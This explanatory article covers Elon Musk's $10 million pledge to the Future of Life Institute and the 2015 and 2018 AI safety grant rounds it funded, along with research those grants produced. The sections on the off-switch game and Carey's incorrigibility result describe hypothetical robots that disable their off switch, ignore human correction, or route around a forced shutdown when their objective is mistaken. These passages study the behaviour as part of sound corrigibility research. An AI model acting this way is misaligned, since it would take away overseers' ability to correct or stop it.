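# Elon Musk's $10 million donation and the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety grants

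## What did Musk pledge, and where did the money go?

On 15 January 2015, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small non-profit, for research on keeping artificial intelligence beneficial. FLI held two grant competitions for work on AI safety, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want and keep them from causing harm. The first, in 2015, led to 37 grants, with an extra $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy saw this round as the first set of grants explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety. The second competition, in 2018, led to ten more grants.

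### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI was new when Musk made the pledge. According to the EA Forum's wiki entry *Future of Life Institute*, five people founded it in 2014: Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who became its president; his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a Harvard student; the physicist Anthony Aguirre; and Jaan Tallinn, whom FLI introduced at its launch event as a founding engineer of Skype (Future of Life Institute, 2014). Almost everyone involved worked unpaid.

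FLI's first big project was a conference in Puerto Rico in the first days of January 2015, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". It brought together 79 participants for three days of talks, and Tallinn alone paid for it, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report*. FLI spent 5% of that year's $2.9 million budget, or about $145,000, on conferences, and most of that went on Puerto Rico.

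Tegmark later wrote about the meeting in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). According to a passage in SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, a study guide to the book, the aim was to move the discussion "from worrying to working", so that researchers would stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on projects they could start at once. Musk was an awkward ally in this. A few months earlier, at the end of an hour on stage about space exploration, he had answered a student's question about AI by saying "we are summoning the demon", and most of the press reported nothing else. Tegmark complained, in an excerpt reproduced in the blog post *Too Short for a Blog Post, Too Long for a Tweet 503* (2025), that such coverage set researchers against each other just when FLI was trying to show them how much they agreed on.

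Two documents came out of the conference. One was an open letter, whose signatories argued that AI had become successful enough to make research on keeping it "robust and beneficial" timely, and that there were concrete things to work on already. By FLI's count it drew more than 8,600 signatures, among them those of many leading AI researchers. The other was a research agenda, which covered economics, law and ethics as well as computer science, and which FLI then used as the basis for its grants. The agenda has four technical headings:

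- **Verification** means proving that a system has the formal properties its designers specified. Alex Aiken of Stanford later won a grant for verifying mathematical properties of AI systems.
- **Validity** means making sure that a system with those properties does not still behave in ways nobody wanted. If a heating controller provably holds a house at 20 degrees, it has passed verification, but its owner may have wanted the heating off while the house was empty.
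- **Security** means protecting a system from people who set out to manipulate it.
- **Control** means keeping humans able to correct or stop a system after it has started running.

### The pledge

The announcement came on 15 January. Musk gave the open letter as his reason. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his statement, as provided by FLI: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk said he agreed with them and was therefore committing $10 million. He relied on the signatories' authority, which suited FLI's aim of making AI safety respectable among the people who build AI.

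Sources differ slightly on when the pledge was announced. According to SuperSummary, Tegmark called the announcement the climax of the conference, while Open Philanthropy places it after the conference. Both can be right if Musk told the participants first and the public later. FLI counted the pledge among the three main results of the meeting, along with the letter and the agenda. Musk had attended the conference and was already an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research center that Tallinn had co-founded and that helped organize the conference.

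FLI's notice of the gift, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015), promised little beyond a "global research program". CSER (2015) added that applicants from any country could compete, and that most of the money would go to technical research on AI, with the rest going to related work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

Musk co-founded OpenAI, then a non-profit, in December 2015 and put about $38 million into it from that month on, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026).

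### How the money moved

The money went through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charitable account whose host pays out grants on the advice of the donor or someone acting for the donor, in this case FLI. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), the call for the second round, describes the process. FLI collects applications, sends them to outside experts, and uses their reviews to advise the fund on which grants to make. The fund pays the researcher's university or other institution, and FLI follows the work through progress reports.

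Under this arrangement, FLI could formally only recommend grants, which is why its lists of winners give each figure under the heading "Amount Recommended". The lists also don't show what each grantee was actually paid. Most of the grants ran for several years, and FLI paid them in installments, with the later ones depending on whether the work was going well, so a grantee could in principle receive less than the listed sum.

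Musk's donation came with conditions. Only $6 million of the $10 million was available for the first round, a ceiling that Open Philanthropy understood to be fixed from the outset. The money also had to go out evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, so any shorter project would leave some of the later years' money unspent. For example, if FLI had given half of the first year's $2 million to one-year projects and half to three-year projects with level budgets, the three-year projects would have needed $1 million in each of the next two years and the one-year projects nothing. FLI would have spent $4 million of the $6 million, with no way to use the rest. Open Philanthropy judged it "essentially impossible" for FLI to use its whole budget if it funded any one- or two-year work.

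Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 helped with both problems because it raised the total and let FLI fund short projects without leaving Musk's money unused. Open Philanthropy also looked for applicants who could spread a one- or two-year plan over a longer period, and many of those it approached agreed.

FLI's yearly spending fits this schedule fairly well. In 2015 it spent $2.9 million, 89% of it on research grants. In 2016 it spent $2.6 million, 84% of it on grants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017). Grants therefore came to about $4.8 million over the two years. Up to $4 million of that could have come from Musk under his yearly limit, and Open Philanthropy's contribution was more than enough to cover the rest. About $1.9 million of the first-round awards would then have remained for 2017 and after.

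### The second round

FLI opened the second competition in December 2017. It noted that many more institutions and funders had entered AI safety by then, but that most worked on problems close to existing machine learning. FLI therefore restricted the new round to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can outperform humans at all cognitive tasks, or can learn to. Applicants had to show that their work was directly relevant to AGI or was a necessary step towards making it safe.

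According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report*, 181 teams requested a total of $47 million. Ten of them won grants. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, lists the awards, which total $2,000,036, roughly 4% of the sum requested. The two largest, at $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe at Yale for a program on AI governance and to Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University for a formal study of how to control a universal AI. The smallest, $78,289, went to James Miller at Smith College for a guide to utility functions, the mathematical descriptions of what an agent prefers. Two of the winners, Stefano Ermon of Stanford and Owain Evans of Oxford, had also won grants in the first round.

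Conn is explicit about the source of the money. Musk donated it, and both rounds belonged to the original $10 million.

### Working the account

With both lists of awards in hand, the sum is simple enough to do.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| 32 project grants, 2015 | $4,756,023 |
| 1 center grant, 2015 | $1,500,000 |
| 4 conference and education grants, 2015 | $448,807 |
| **First round, all 37 awards** | **$6,704,830** |
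| Less Open Philanthropy's contribution | −$1,186,000 |
| Musk's share of the first round | $5,518,830 |
| 10 grants, 2018 | $2,000,036 |
| **Musk's money in the two rounds** | **$7,518,866** |
| Remainder of the $10 million | $2,481,134 |

The project grants went to small teams. The largest was $342,727, for Stuart Russell's work at Berkeley on value alignment, which means making an AI system's objectives match what people want. The only center grant was more than four times as large and took up over a fifth of the round. It went to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford to found a research center on AI strategy. Most of the money still went to technical work, as promised: about $4.0 million, or 60%, judging by the titles of the 37 awards. This count treats Bostrom's center, the conference and education grants, and the projects on policy, forecasting, economics and research ethics as non-technical.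 A few projects could be classed either way, but too few to change the majority.

The first-round grants in the table add up to about $6.7 million, which does not match the published totals. FLI's 2015 report gives $7 million in one place and $7.1 million in two others, and its 2016 report repeats the higher figure. The $7 million could be $6.7 million rounded up, but the $7.1 million could not. The higher figure probably describes the money available rather than the money awarded. Musk's ceiling of $6 million plus Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 comes to $7,186,000, which is close to FLI's figure and nearly half a million dollars more than the grants it listed. The difference may have paid for running the competition, or it may have stayed in the fund because of the three-year rule, but FLI's published totals do not show which.

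If the first round used all $6 million of Musk's money, the two rounds together account for $8 million of the pledge, leaving about $2 million. Based on the listed awards instead, about $2.5 million remains.

Neither grant list shows where that remainder went. The lists cover what FLI recommended for researchers, so the gap is not evidence that Musk failed to pay his full pledge. Some of his money may have gone to FLI's other expenses for the program, such as peer review, which has its own line in the 2015 accounts.

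The Musk Foundation sent FLI $4 million in 2021, according to its tax filing, cited in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022). Alexander does not connect this payment with the 2015 pledge. It is too large to be only the last installment of the pledge, though it could include that installment. FLI's current online summary of its funding, *Finances*, credits Musk with "seed funding" for the grant program but gives no amount. It adds that FLI no longer takes donations from companies trying to build AGI, and it names Musk's SpaceXAI as one of them.

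## How were the 37 projects chosen?

FLI chose the 37 projects in a little over five months. It published a request for proposals on 22 January 2015, a week after Musk's pledge. About 300 teams sent in short proposals, and FLI invited roughly a quarter of them to write long ones. A panel chose the final list in late June, and FLI announced the winners on 1 July.

### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes two kinds of award. A project grant of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would support a small group for up to three years. A center grant of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million would fund a new research center, and FLI wanted centers only for AI policy and forecasting. FLI required both kinds of proposal to be "topical" and "impactful".

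To count as topical, a proposal had to aim to make AI more robust or more beneficial, not just more capable. Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition, compared the difference to that between an engineer who makes a nuclear reactor more efficient and a safety engineer who makes sure it doesn't blow up (Vanian, 2015, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*).

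Within that limit, FLI gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if it came to far exceed the systems of 2015. Applicants could study advanced AI directly or take a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be a first step towards the larger one. The second option let in much ordinary computer science, where robustness and capability are hard to separate. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes a project summary by Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech on deep networks, the many-layered neural networks behind most of today's AI. Part of the project aimed to estimate how far to trust a network's output, so that a robot could hold back from a dangerous maneuver. Another part aimed to make training these networks more automatic and less likely to fail, which would also help anyone who just wanted a more capable system.

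The "impactful" test measured expected positive impact per dollar. FLI listed eight factors for reviewers to weigh, including scientific merit, the team's qualifications and the chance of opening up a new line of research. A risky project could do well because the test considered its chance of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding. So a project with a 10% chance of working was worth as much as one with a 50% chance if its success would matter five times as much.

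FLI also wanted to fund work that nobody else would. It told applicants that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US military's research agency DARPA or a corporate laboratory, and vice versa. The risk was that researchers would relabel what they were already doing. In its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), FLI called this "fishing for money" and said it would reject such proposals and would not renew any it had funded by mistake. Relabeling is hard to spot in a proposal. About a year and a half after the projects started, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had become somewhat more concerned about proposals that dealt with safety in name only while the researchers continued their earlier work.

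### From 300 applications to 37

In their first proposal, teams applying for a project grant had to summarize their idea in 300 to 500 words and explain why it was topical and impactful. They also submitted a budget description of at most 200 words and the lead researcher's CV. FLI set no formal qualifications for lead researchers and encouraged people who had never published in the area to apply. The deadline was 1 March, less than six weeks after FLI published its request for proposals.

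The response surprised FLI, given the short notice and the unusual subject. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million, which FLI later put at $105 million. The later total works out to about $350,000 per application, and FLI had about $6 million to give. By 30 March, expert reviewers had assessed the applications, and FLI had invited roughly the strongest quarter, about 75 teams, to continue.

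The full proposals, due on 17 May, could run to 15 pages, or 20 for a center, and had to include a detailed budget and a list of the senior researchers' other funding. Outside experts reviewed them in confidence. A panel of scientists then ranked the proposals and could adjust their budgets. Both steps had to fit into the six weeks before the announcement. *Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016) dates the first payments to 1 September 2015 and the end of the multi-year grants to 31 August 2018.

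About 12% of the applicants won a grant, compared with about half of the teams that FLI invited to write a full proposal. The first screening, based on about a page of text, therefore removed far more applicants than the panel did.

Open Philanthropy's contribution affected how many proposals were funded. Around May, it told FLI that it planned to give at least $1 million. It set the exact amount in connection with the panel meeting, choosing enough to cover all the proposals the panel considered strongest. About eight of the 37 projects eventually funded had been below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute.

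### Who did the judging

*Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2015, counts 16 grant reviewers but doesn't name them or say at which stage they worked. FLI said it was following the standard practice of protecting reviewers' identities. It described the first-stage reviewers only as experts in AI, law and economics, most of them professors and some from industry.

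People from outside FLI also helped run the competition. Dewey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford institute that Nick Bostrom directed, was closely involved in administering it. He later joined Open Philanthropy to run its work on AI risk. Howie Lempel, then Open Philanthropy's program officer for global catastrophic risks, read first-stage applications and helped with logistics. He also designed the final budgets for a number of grants to fit the three-year schedule attached to Musk's money. Open Philanthropy thought that about ten projects would probably have been worse off without this work.

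Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second stage, and ten advanced. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that these ten would have been eliminated without his support. Four of them won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn.

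Open Philanthropy took the four successes as a sign that Amodei's presence had probably been good for the process. This is weak evidence, because he also took part in the panel's meetings and so had a say in the decisions used to support his choices. Four out of ten is also slightly below the success rate for all invited teams, though that is to be expected of proposals that had only just got through.

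Open Philanthropy considered the panel strong and found that it consistently based its recommendations on quality, without unduly favoring either mainstream academics or people already working on AI safety. Both groups won grants, and at least eight of the 37 went to people or organizations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and had taken up AI risk early. But Open Philanthropy's own adviser had served on the panel, and FLI staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's write-up before publication.

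Before the second stage, FLI polled its reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many proposals were high-quality. Open Philanthropy read the proposals itself and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. It attributed the difference to FLI's double role as a partner in choosing the best research and an organization asking for money.

### Winners from FLI's advisory board

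Several applicants had formal ties to FLI. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015), which gave the opening date for applications, also announced that Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at the University of Padova, had joined FLI's scientific advisory board. Stuart Russell and Bostrom were also on the board, and Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* lists Bostrom as a member alongside Musk.

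These three board members won the three largest awards of the round. Together they received $2,117,727, or 32% of the money.

Neither the request for proposals nor the FAQ contains a rule on conflicts of interest, such as requiring panel members to leave the room when a colleague's proposal comes up, though FLI may have had an unpublished one. A seat on the advisory board doesn't imply a vote on grants, and no account by FLI or Open Philanthropy lists Russell, Rossi or Bostrom as judges. Their success may also reflect their standing in the field, since FLI had filled its board with prominent people, who tend to win grants. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Rossi was president of one of the field's main international conferences. But because the reviewers' names are secret, outsiders can't check how FLI handled these applications.

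Open Philanthropy disclosed more about its own ties. The fullest version of its write-up, *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), is on the website of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy, and has a section on relationships. Dewey was a friend and former coworker of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision to fund FLI. Five applicants, like Beckstead, had worked for FHI or held an associate position there. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff.

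### What applicants complained about

Most of what is known about the applicants' perspective comes from Open Philanthropy, which talked to some of them during the competition and passed on their concerns to FLI.

Some applicants couldn't tell what kind of research was eligible. Open Philanthropy thought this was partly unavoidable because the subject was so new. FLI's rule of thumb was that any project focused on making AI more robust or beneficial was eligible, but this was so broad that a computer scientist couldn't learn much from it about where the limits were.

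Others had trouble with overhead, the share of a grant that a university takes for its general running costs. FLI capped it at 15%, and applicants were unsure when, or whether, to negotiate this with their universities. The cap left more money for research. If a university normally adds 50% to the direct cost of research, a $250,000 grant leaves about $167,000 for the research itself, compared with about $217,000 at 15%. FLI offered to connect applicants with other organizations that could administer a grant if their own institution refused the terms.

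The most serious complaint was about budgets. On the advice of first-stage reviewers, FLI told the finalists that it expected a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and a significantly higher rate again for $100,000 projects. In the email, which GiveWell reproduces, FLI urged them to "do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". FLI reasoned that the panel would rather approve many small projects than a few large ones, and that a team could start small and apply for more later. Applicants were therefore writing up to 15 pages for less money than they had planned on.

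Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing for this reason, though all of those it spoke to stayed in. Some teams with strong proposals from leading institutions did withdraw between the stages. Open Philanthropy never got to ask them why, but it suspected that the budget pressure had contributed. It also suspected that the withdrawals might partly explain why few of the winning projects were about deep learning, which was already a leading topic in AI research by 2015. Only Li's project has deep networks in its title, and it received $121,642, less than 2% of the money. Titles are a crude measure, since projects such as Percy Liang's at Stanford dealt with machine learning in general.

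Applicants also worried about who was on the panel. Lempel passed this on with their other concerns and asked FLI for several changes to how it communicated with applicants, most of which he believed FLI made. All the recorded changes concern communication, and Open Philanthropy reports none to the overhead cap or the preference for small budgets. Its main lesson for future competitions was to have people from the field read messages to applicants before they are sent.

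Grantees faced another problem after the awards, because most projects were to run for several years but were funded through a series of one-year grants. This made it harder to plan hires and get them approved by their universities. Open Philanthropy blamed the structure of FLI's funding, and Musk's yearly limit fits that explanation. But FLI had also planned to move money between projects every year. It warned in its FAQ that a committee would probably end some grants early, reduce others and offer to increase a few.

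### What FLI funded

The 37 awards came to $6.7 million, about 6% of the $105 million that applicants had requested. The Future of Life Institute's current page on the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million.

The table shows the seven largest awards, followed by four smaller ones in directions that Open Philanthropy singled out as promising or useful.

| Recipient | Subject | Amount |
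|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Research center on AI strategy and policy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Value alignment | $342,727 |
| Francesca Rossi, Padova | Ethical limits on joint decisions by people and machines | $275,000 |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Detecting failures in machine learning | $255,160 |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Reasoning under uncertainty with guaranteed accuracy | $250,000 |
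| Benja Fallenstein, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Aligning superintelligent systems with human interests | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Learning people's values from their imperfect choices | $227,212 |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Systems that notice when a situation is unfamiliar | $200,000 |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Systems that explain their decisions | $200,000 |
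| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Systems that act as a human overseer would have chosen | $50,000 |
| Katja Grace, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | AI Impacts, a forecasting project | $49,310 |

Awards ranged from $20,000, for Kaj Sotala's study of how AI systems might learn human concepts, to Bostrom's $1.5 million, the most FLI had said it would pay for a center. The median was $125,000. Ten of the 32 project grants were below the request's approximate minimum of $100,000, and none came near the $500,000 maximum. Five fell between $98,000 and $101,000, which suggests that some finalists had acted on FLI's email. Open Philanthropy was later surprised at how cheap many projects were. A typical three-year grant for one of these cheaper projects paid around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost.

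FLI had given a very rough estimate of how it would divide the money between fields, but left the final split to depend on the applications. How closely the grants matched this estimate depends on how one classifies machine ethics, the attempt to build moral principles into AI systems. Three large projects, by Rossi, Vincent Conitzer of Duke and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington, were on machine ethics. They used computer science methods, but the request for proposals lists machine ethics under law and ethics.

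| Field | FLI's expectation | Awarded, machine ethics as computer science | Awarded, machine ethics as ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Policy and forecasting | 20% | 26% | 26% |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 7% | 17% |
| Education and conferences | 15% | 7% | 7% |

If the three projects count as ethics, FLI's spending was close to its plan in every area except policy and education. Policy exceeded its expected share because Bostrom's center alone received 22% of the total, more than FLI had expected to spend on the whole area. Education received about $450,000, less than half of the expected $1 million, or 15% of the total.

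## What did the funded research find?

Russell's group at Berkeley proved that a robot that is unsure what people want can have a reason to let them switch it off. Evans and two colleagues at Stanford built a program that can infer people's preferences even when people act against those preferences. Both results need a fairly accurate model of the person, which is hard to get. Liang's group at Stanford worked on a more immediate problem, measuring how much damage an attacker can do by tampering with the data a system learns from.

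### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

According to Kumar, Russell's project aimed to create a mathematical framework for value alignment. It started from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a program infers someone's goals from their behavior.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) lists FLI among its funders and describes two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for value alignment. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts their goal would want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of getting the person what they want. Second, IRL assumes the person acts as if the robot weren't there. Someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot very little about where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

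Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, the rule that gives each outcome its value. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each reward function the human might have, and updates it by watching the human. Because the reward is shared, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, and neither behavior has to be programmed.

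The best human behavior in this game differs from an ordinary demonstration. In the paper's example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples very slightly more. An expert who does the best thing at each step makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot concludes that the human cares about both and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This loses 0.02 in the first step but gains about 4 in the second. In the best solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while the expert does so only at exactly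 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid in which some areas were worth more than others. A demonstrator steered the robot for the first half of the game, then the robot acted alone from a random position. In the example they show, the expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator trying to teach visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots did better after the teaching demonstrations. The demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people would teach this way.

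Games in which two players hold different information are usually extremely hard to solve. CIRL is easier because the reward function is the only information the human has that the robot lacks, so the game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent. That problem is still difficult to solve for realistic tasks. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later cut the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

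### The off-switch game

A robot with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which also credits FLI, uses CIRL to analyze when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, it can switch itself off, or it can defer by telling the human its plan and waiting while the human either allows the action or presses the switch.

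Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the human, and the robot doesn't know which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who always chooses rightly | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability p | 10 − 10p | −6p | 5 − 8p |

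Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes is worth 5, compared with 2 for acting at once, because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm. If the human errs with probability p, deferring is worth 5 − 8p, so it beats acting only when p is below 0.375. Deferring to a human who decides by tossing a coin (p = 0.5) is worth only 1, so the robot would do better to disable the switch.

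Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version. If the human is rational, deferring to them is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reason is the same as for the value of information. The robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good, and having that information can't hurt a robot that uses it well.

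A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by deferring to a human. If it knows an action is worth +10, it gets 10 by acting and 10 by deferring to a human who never errs. Any chance of human error makes deferring worse. So the robot's willingness to be switched off comes entirely from its uncertainty about what the human wants.

For a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives a formula for the advantage of deferring over the next best option:

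Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is less certain and when the human is more discerning. The paper's opposite example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

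Making robots as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledged a limitation of their model: the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about the human's wishes some other way might disable the switch first, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

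### What if the robot's model is wrong?

The theorem assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a paper supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Carey (2017) showed what can happen when this assumption is false.

In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely preferences the human has. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the reward function, so that the robot values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty robot is still unsure about the human's preferences, but it rates the risky action above the safe one under both possibilities, so nothing the human says can change its choice. The error and the bad preference coincide in 5% of cases, and the outcome in each is worth −50.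 This lowers the average result by 2.5, while the most the human can gain is 2.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem. In the example with +10 and −6, a robot whose prior rules out −6 is certain that the action is good, so it gains nothing by deferring.

Carey then tried forcing the robot to shut down when told to. This restored a positive result of 0.9, but only if the robot couldn't avoid situations where the human could give the order. When Carey added a way around such a situation, the faulty robot took it. He suggested a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately, along with some incentive for the robot to keep it, but left open how to create that incentive.

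Some Berkeley researchers, including Russell, had already proposed a safeguard against wrong models. Their robot obeys orders for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the human from then on. Carey responded with a counterexample in which the robot can't tell two different actions apart. Because the human seems to choose the same action every time, the robot predicts the choices perfectly and passes the test, then keeps choosing the wrong one of the two. The safeguard still seems useful, but it can only catch errors that lead to bad predictions.

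*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalized the original result to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. The result no longer requires the robot's belief to follow a bell curve or human mistakes to fit a particular model, assumptions the paper calls unrealistic. Carey's problem remains, because a robot can calculate all five statistics correctly from a wrong belief.

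Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves warned that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct, and had left the problem of wrong models to future work. Carey's objection is about how useful the theorem is in practice, and doesn't refute it. Carey has a strong point, because people mostly need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake.

Researchers are still working on these games, which they now usually call assistance games. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the human and the AI may each see only part of the situation. Even a perfectly rational human can press the switch at the wrong moment if they are missing key facts. In the example above, such a mistake lowers the robot's payoff exactly as much as one caused by bad judgment.

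Other work has made the games bigger and easier to solve. Earlier studies used around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games repeated over many rounds. Over time, the two players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have earned. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally intractable.

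The original argument for teaching has also held up. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot using ordinary IRL can stay uncertain about the true goal even when the human acts perfectly. Suppose filling the kettle is the only good first step for making tea, but one of two equally good first steps for making coffee. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to tea and coffee, seeing someone fill the kettle raises the probability of tea to only two-thirds.

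These papers improve what a robot can do when the game describes the human correctly. Carey's objection still applies, because a better algorithm for solving the game doesn't help a robot that has the wrong reward function.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

IRL programs usually treat a person's bad choices as random slips, but many human mistakes follow a pattern. A program that observes someone smoking every day will infer that they want to smoke, even if they are desperate to quit.

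*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) acknowledged an FLI grant for work on learning people's preferences. Its model allows for people who have false beliefs and people whose preferences change as a temptation gets closer. It represents the changing preferences with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and k measures impatience. If k is 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the two are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to them now. When day 30 comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

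The program models many possible people, each with their own preferences, beliefs, impatience and tendency to act at random. Some are "naive" and don't foresee that they will change their minds, while others are "sophisticated" and do. The program then uses Bayes' rule to find which of these people would be most likely to act as the observed person did.

Evans and colleagues tested it on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. A naive agent sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut store and gives in. From this the program can infer that the agent values the café more than the donuts, but not by much, or it would have kept walking. A sophisticated agent takes a longer route to the café to avoid the temptation. If the noodle shop is closed, though, an agent that takes the long route may instead have wanted noodles and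 not known about the closure.

In the main comparison with human judges, an agent went to the donut store twice and took the long route to the café once. A standard model inferred that the agent preferred donuts. The new model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 human judges also thought it did.

This is weak evidence of a match. The paper gives a margin of 7 percentage points for the human figure, so the judges may have been evenly split. If 50 people each gave one yes-or-no answer, the margin would normally be about 14 points. The two numbers also measure different things, since one is the model's confidence and the other is a share of people.

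The judges' explanations are better evidence. When 120 people knew that the agent was well informed and had seen it choose the café before, they rated temptation as the best explanation for both routes. Without that background, people more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference, and their three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's top three. So people seem to consider bias and ignorance when they judge what someone wants. The experiments had no independent measure of the agent's preferences, so they don't show whether these judgments are correct.

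The project had promised tests on real-world data, but this paper left them for later. Kumar describes a second 2015 paper, which also modeled people who plan only a short way ahead. It found that programs that assume people choose perfectly can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Evans's team also wrote a free online textbook, agentmodels.org, with software for building such models.

By 2018, Evans was more doubtful about learning values from behavior alone. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an interview with Davey (2018), he described someone who promises to clean the house but goes to a party instead. The same behavior could come from a bias or from really valuing living for the moment. Evans said that one result of the work was "realizing that this is very difficult". By then, he and Stuhlmüller had started a project on amplification, a method invented by Paul Christiano,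 another grantee, in which people use AI to help them think through decisions.

### Protecting systems from bad data

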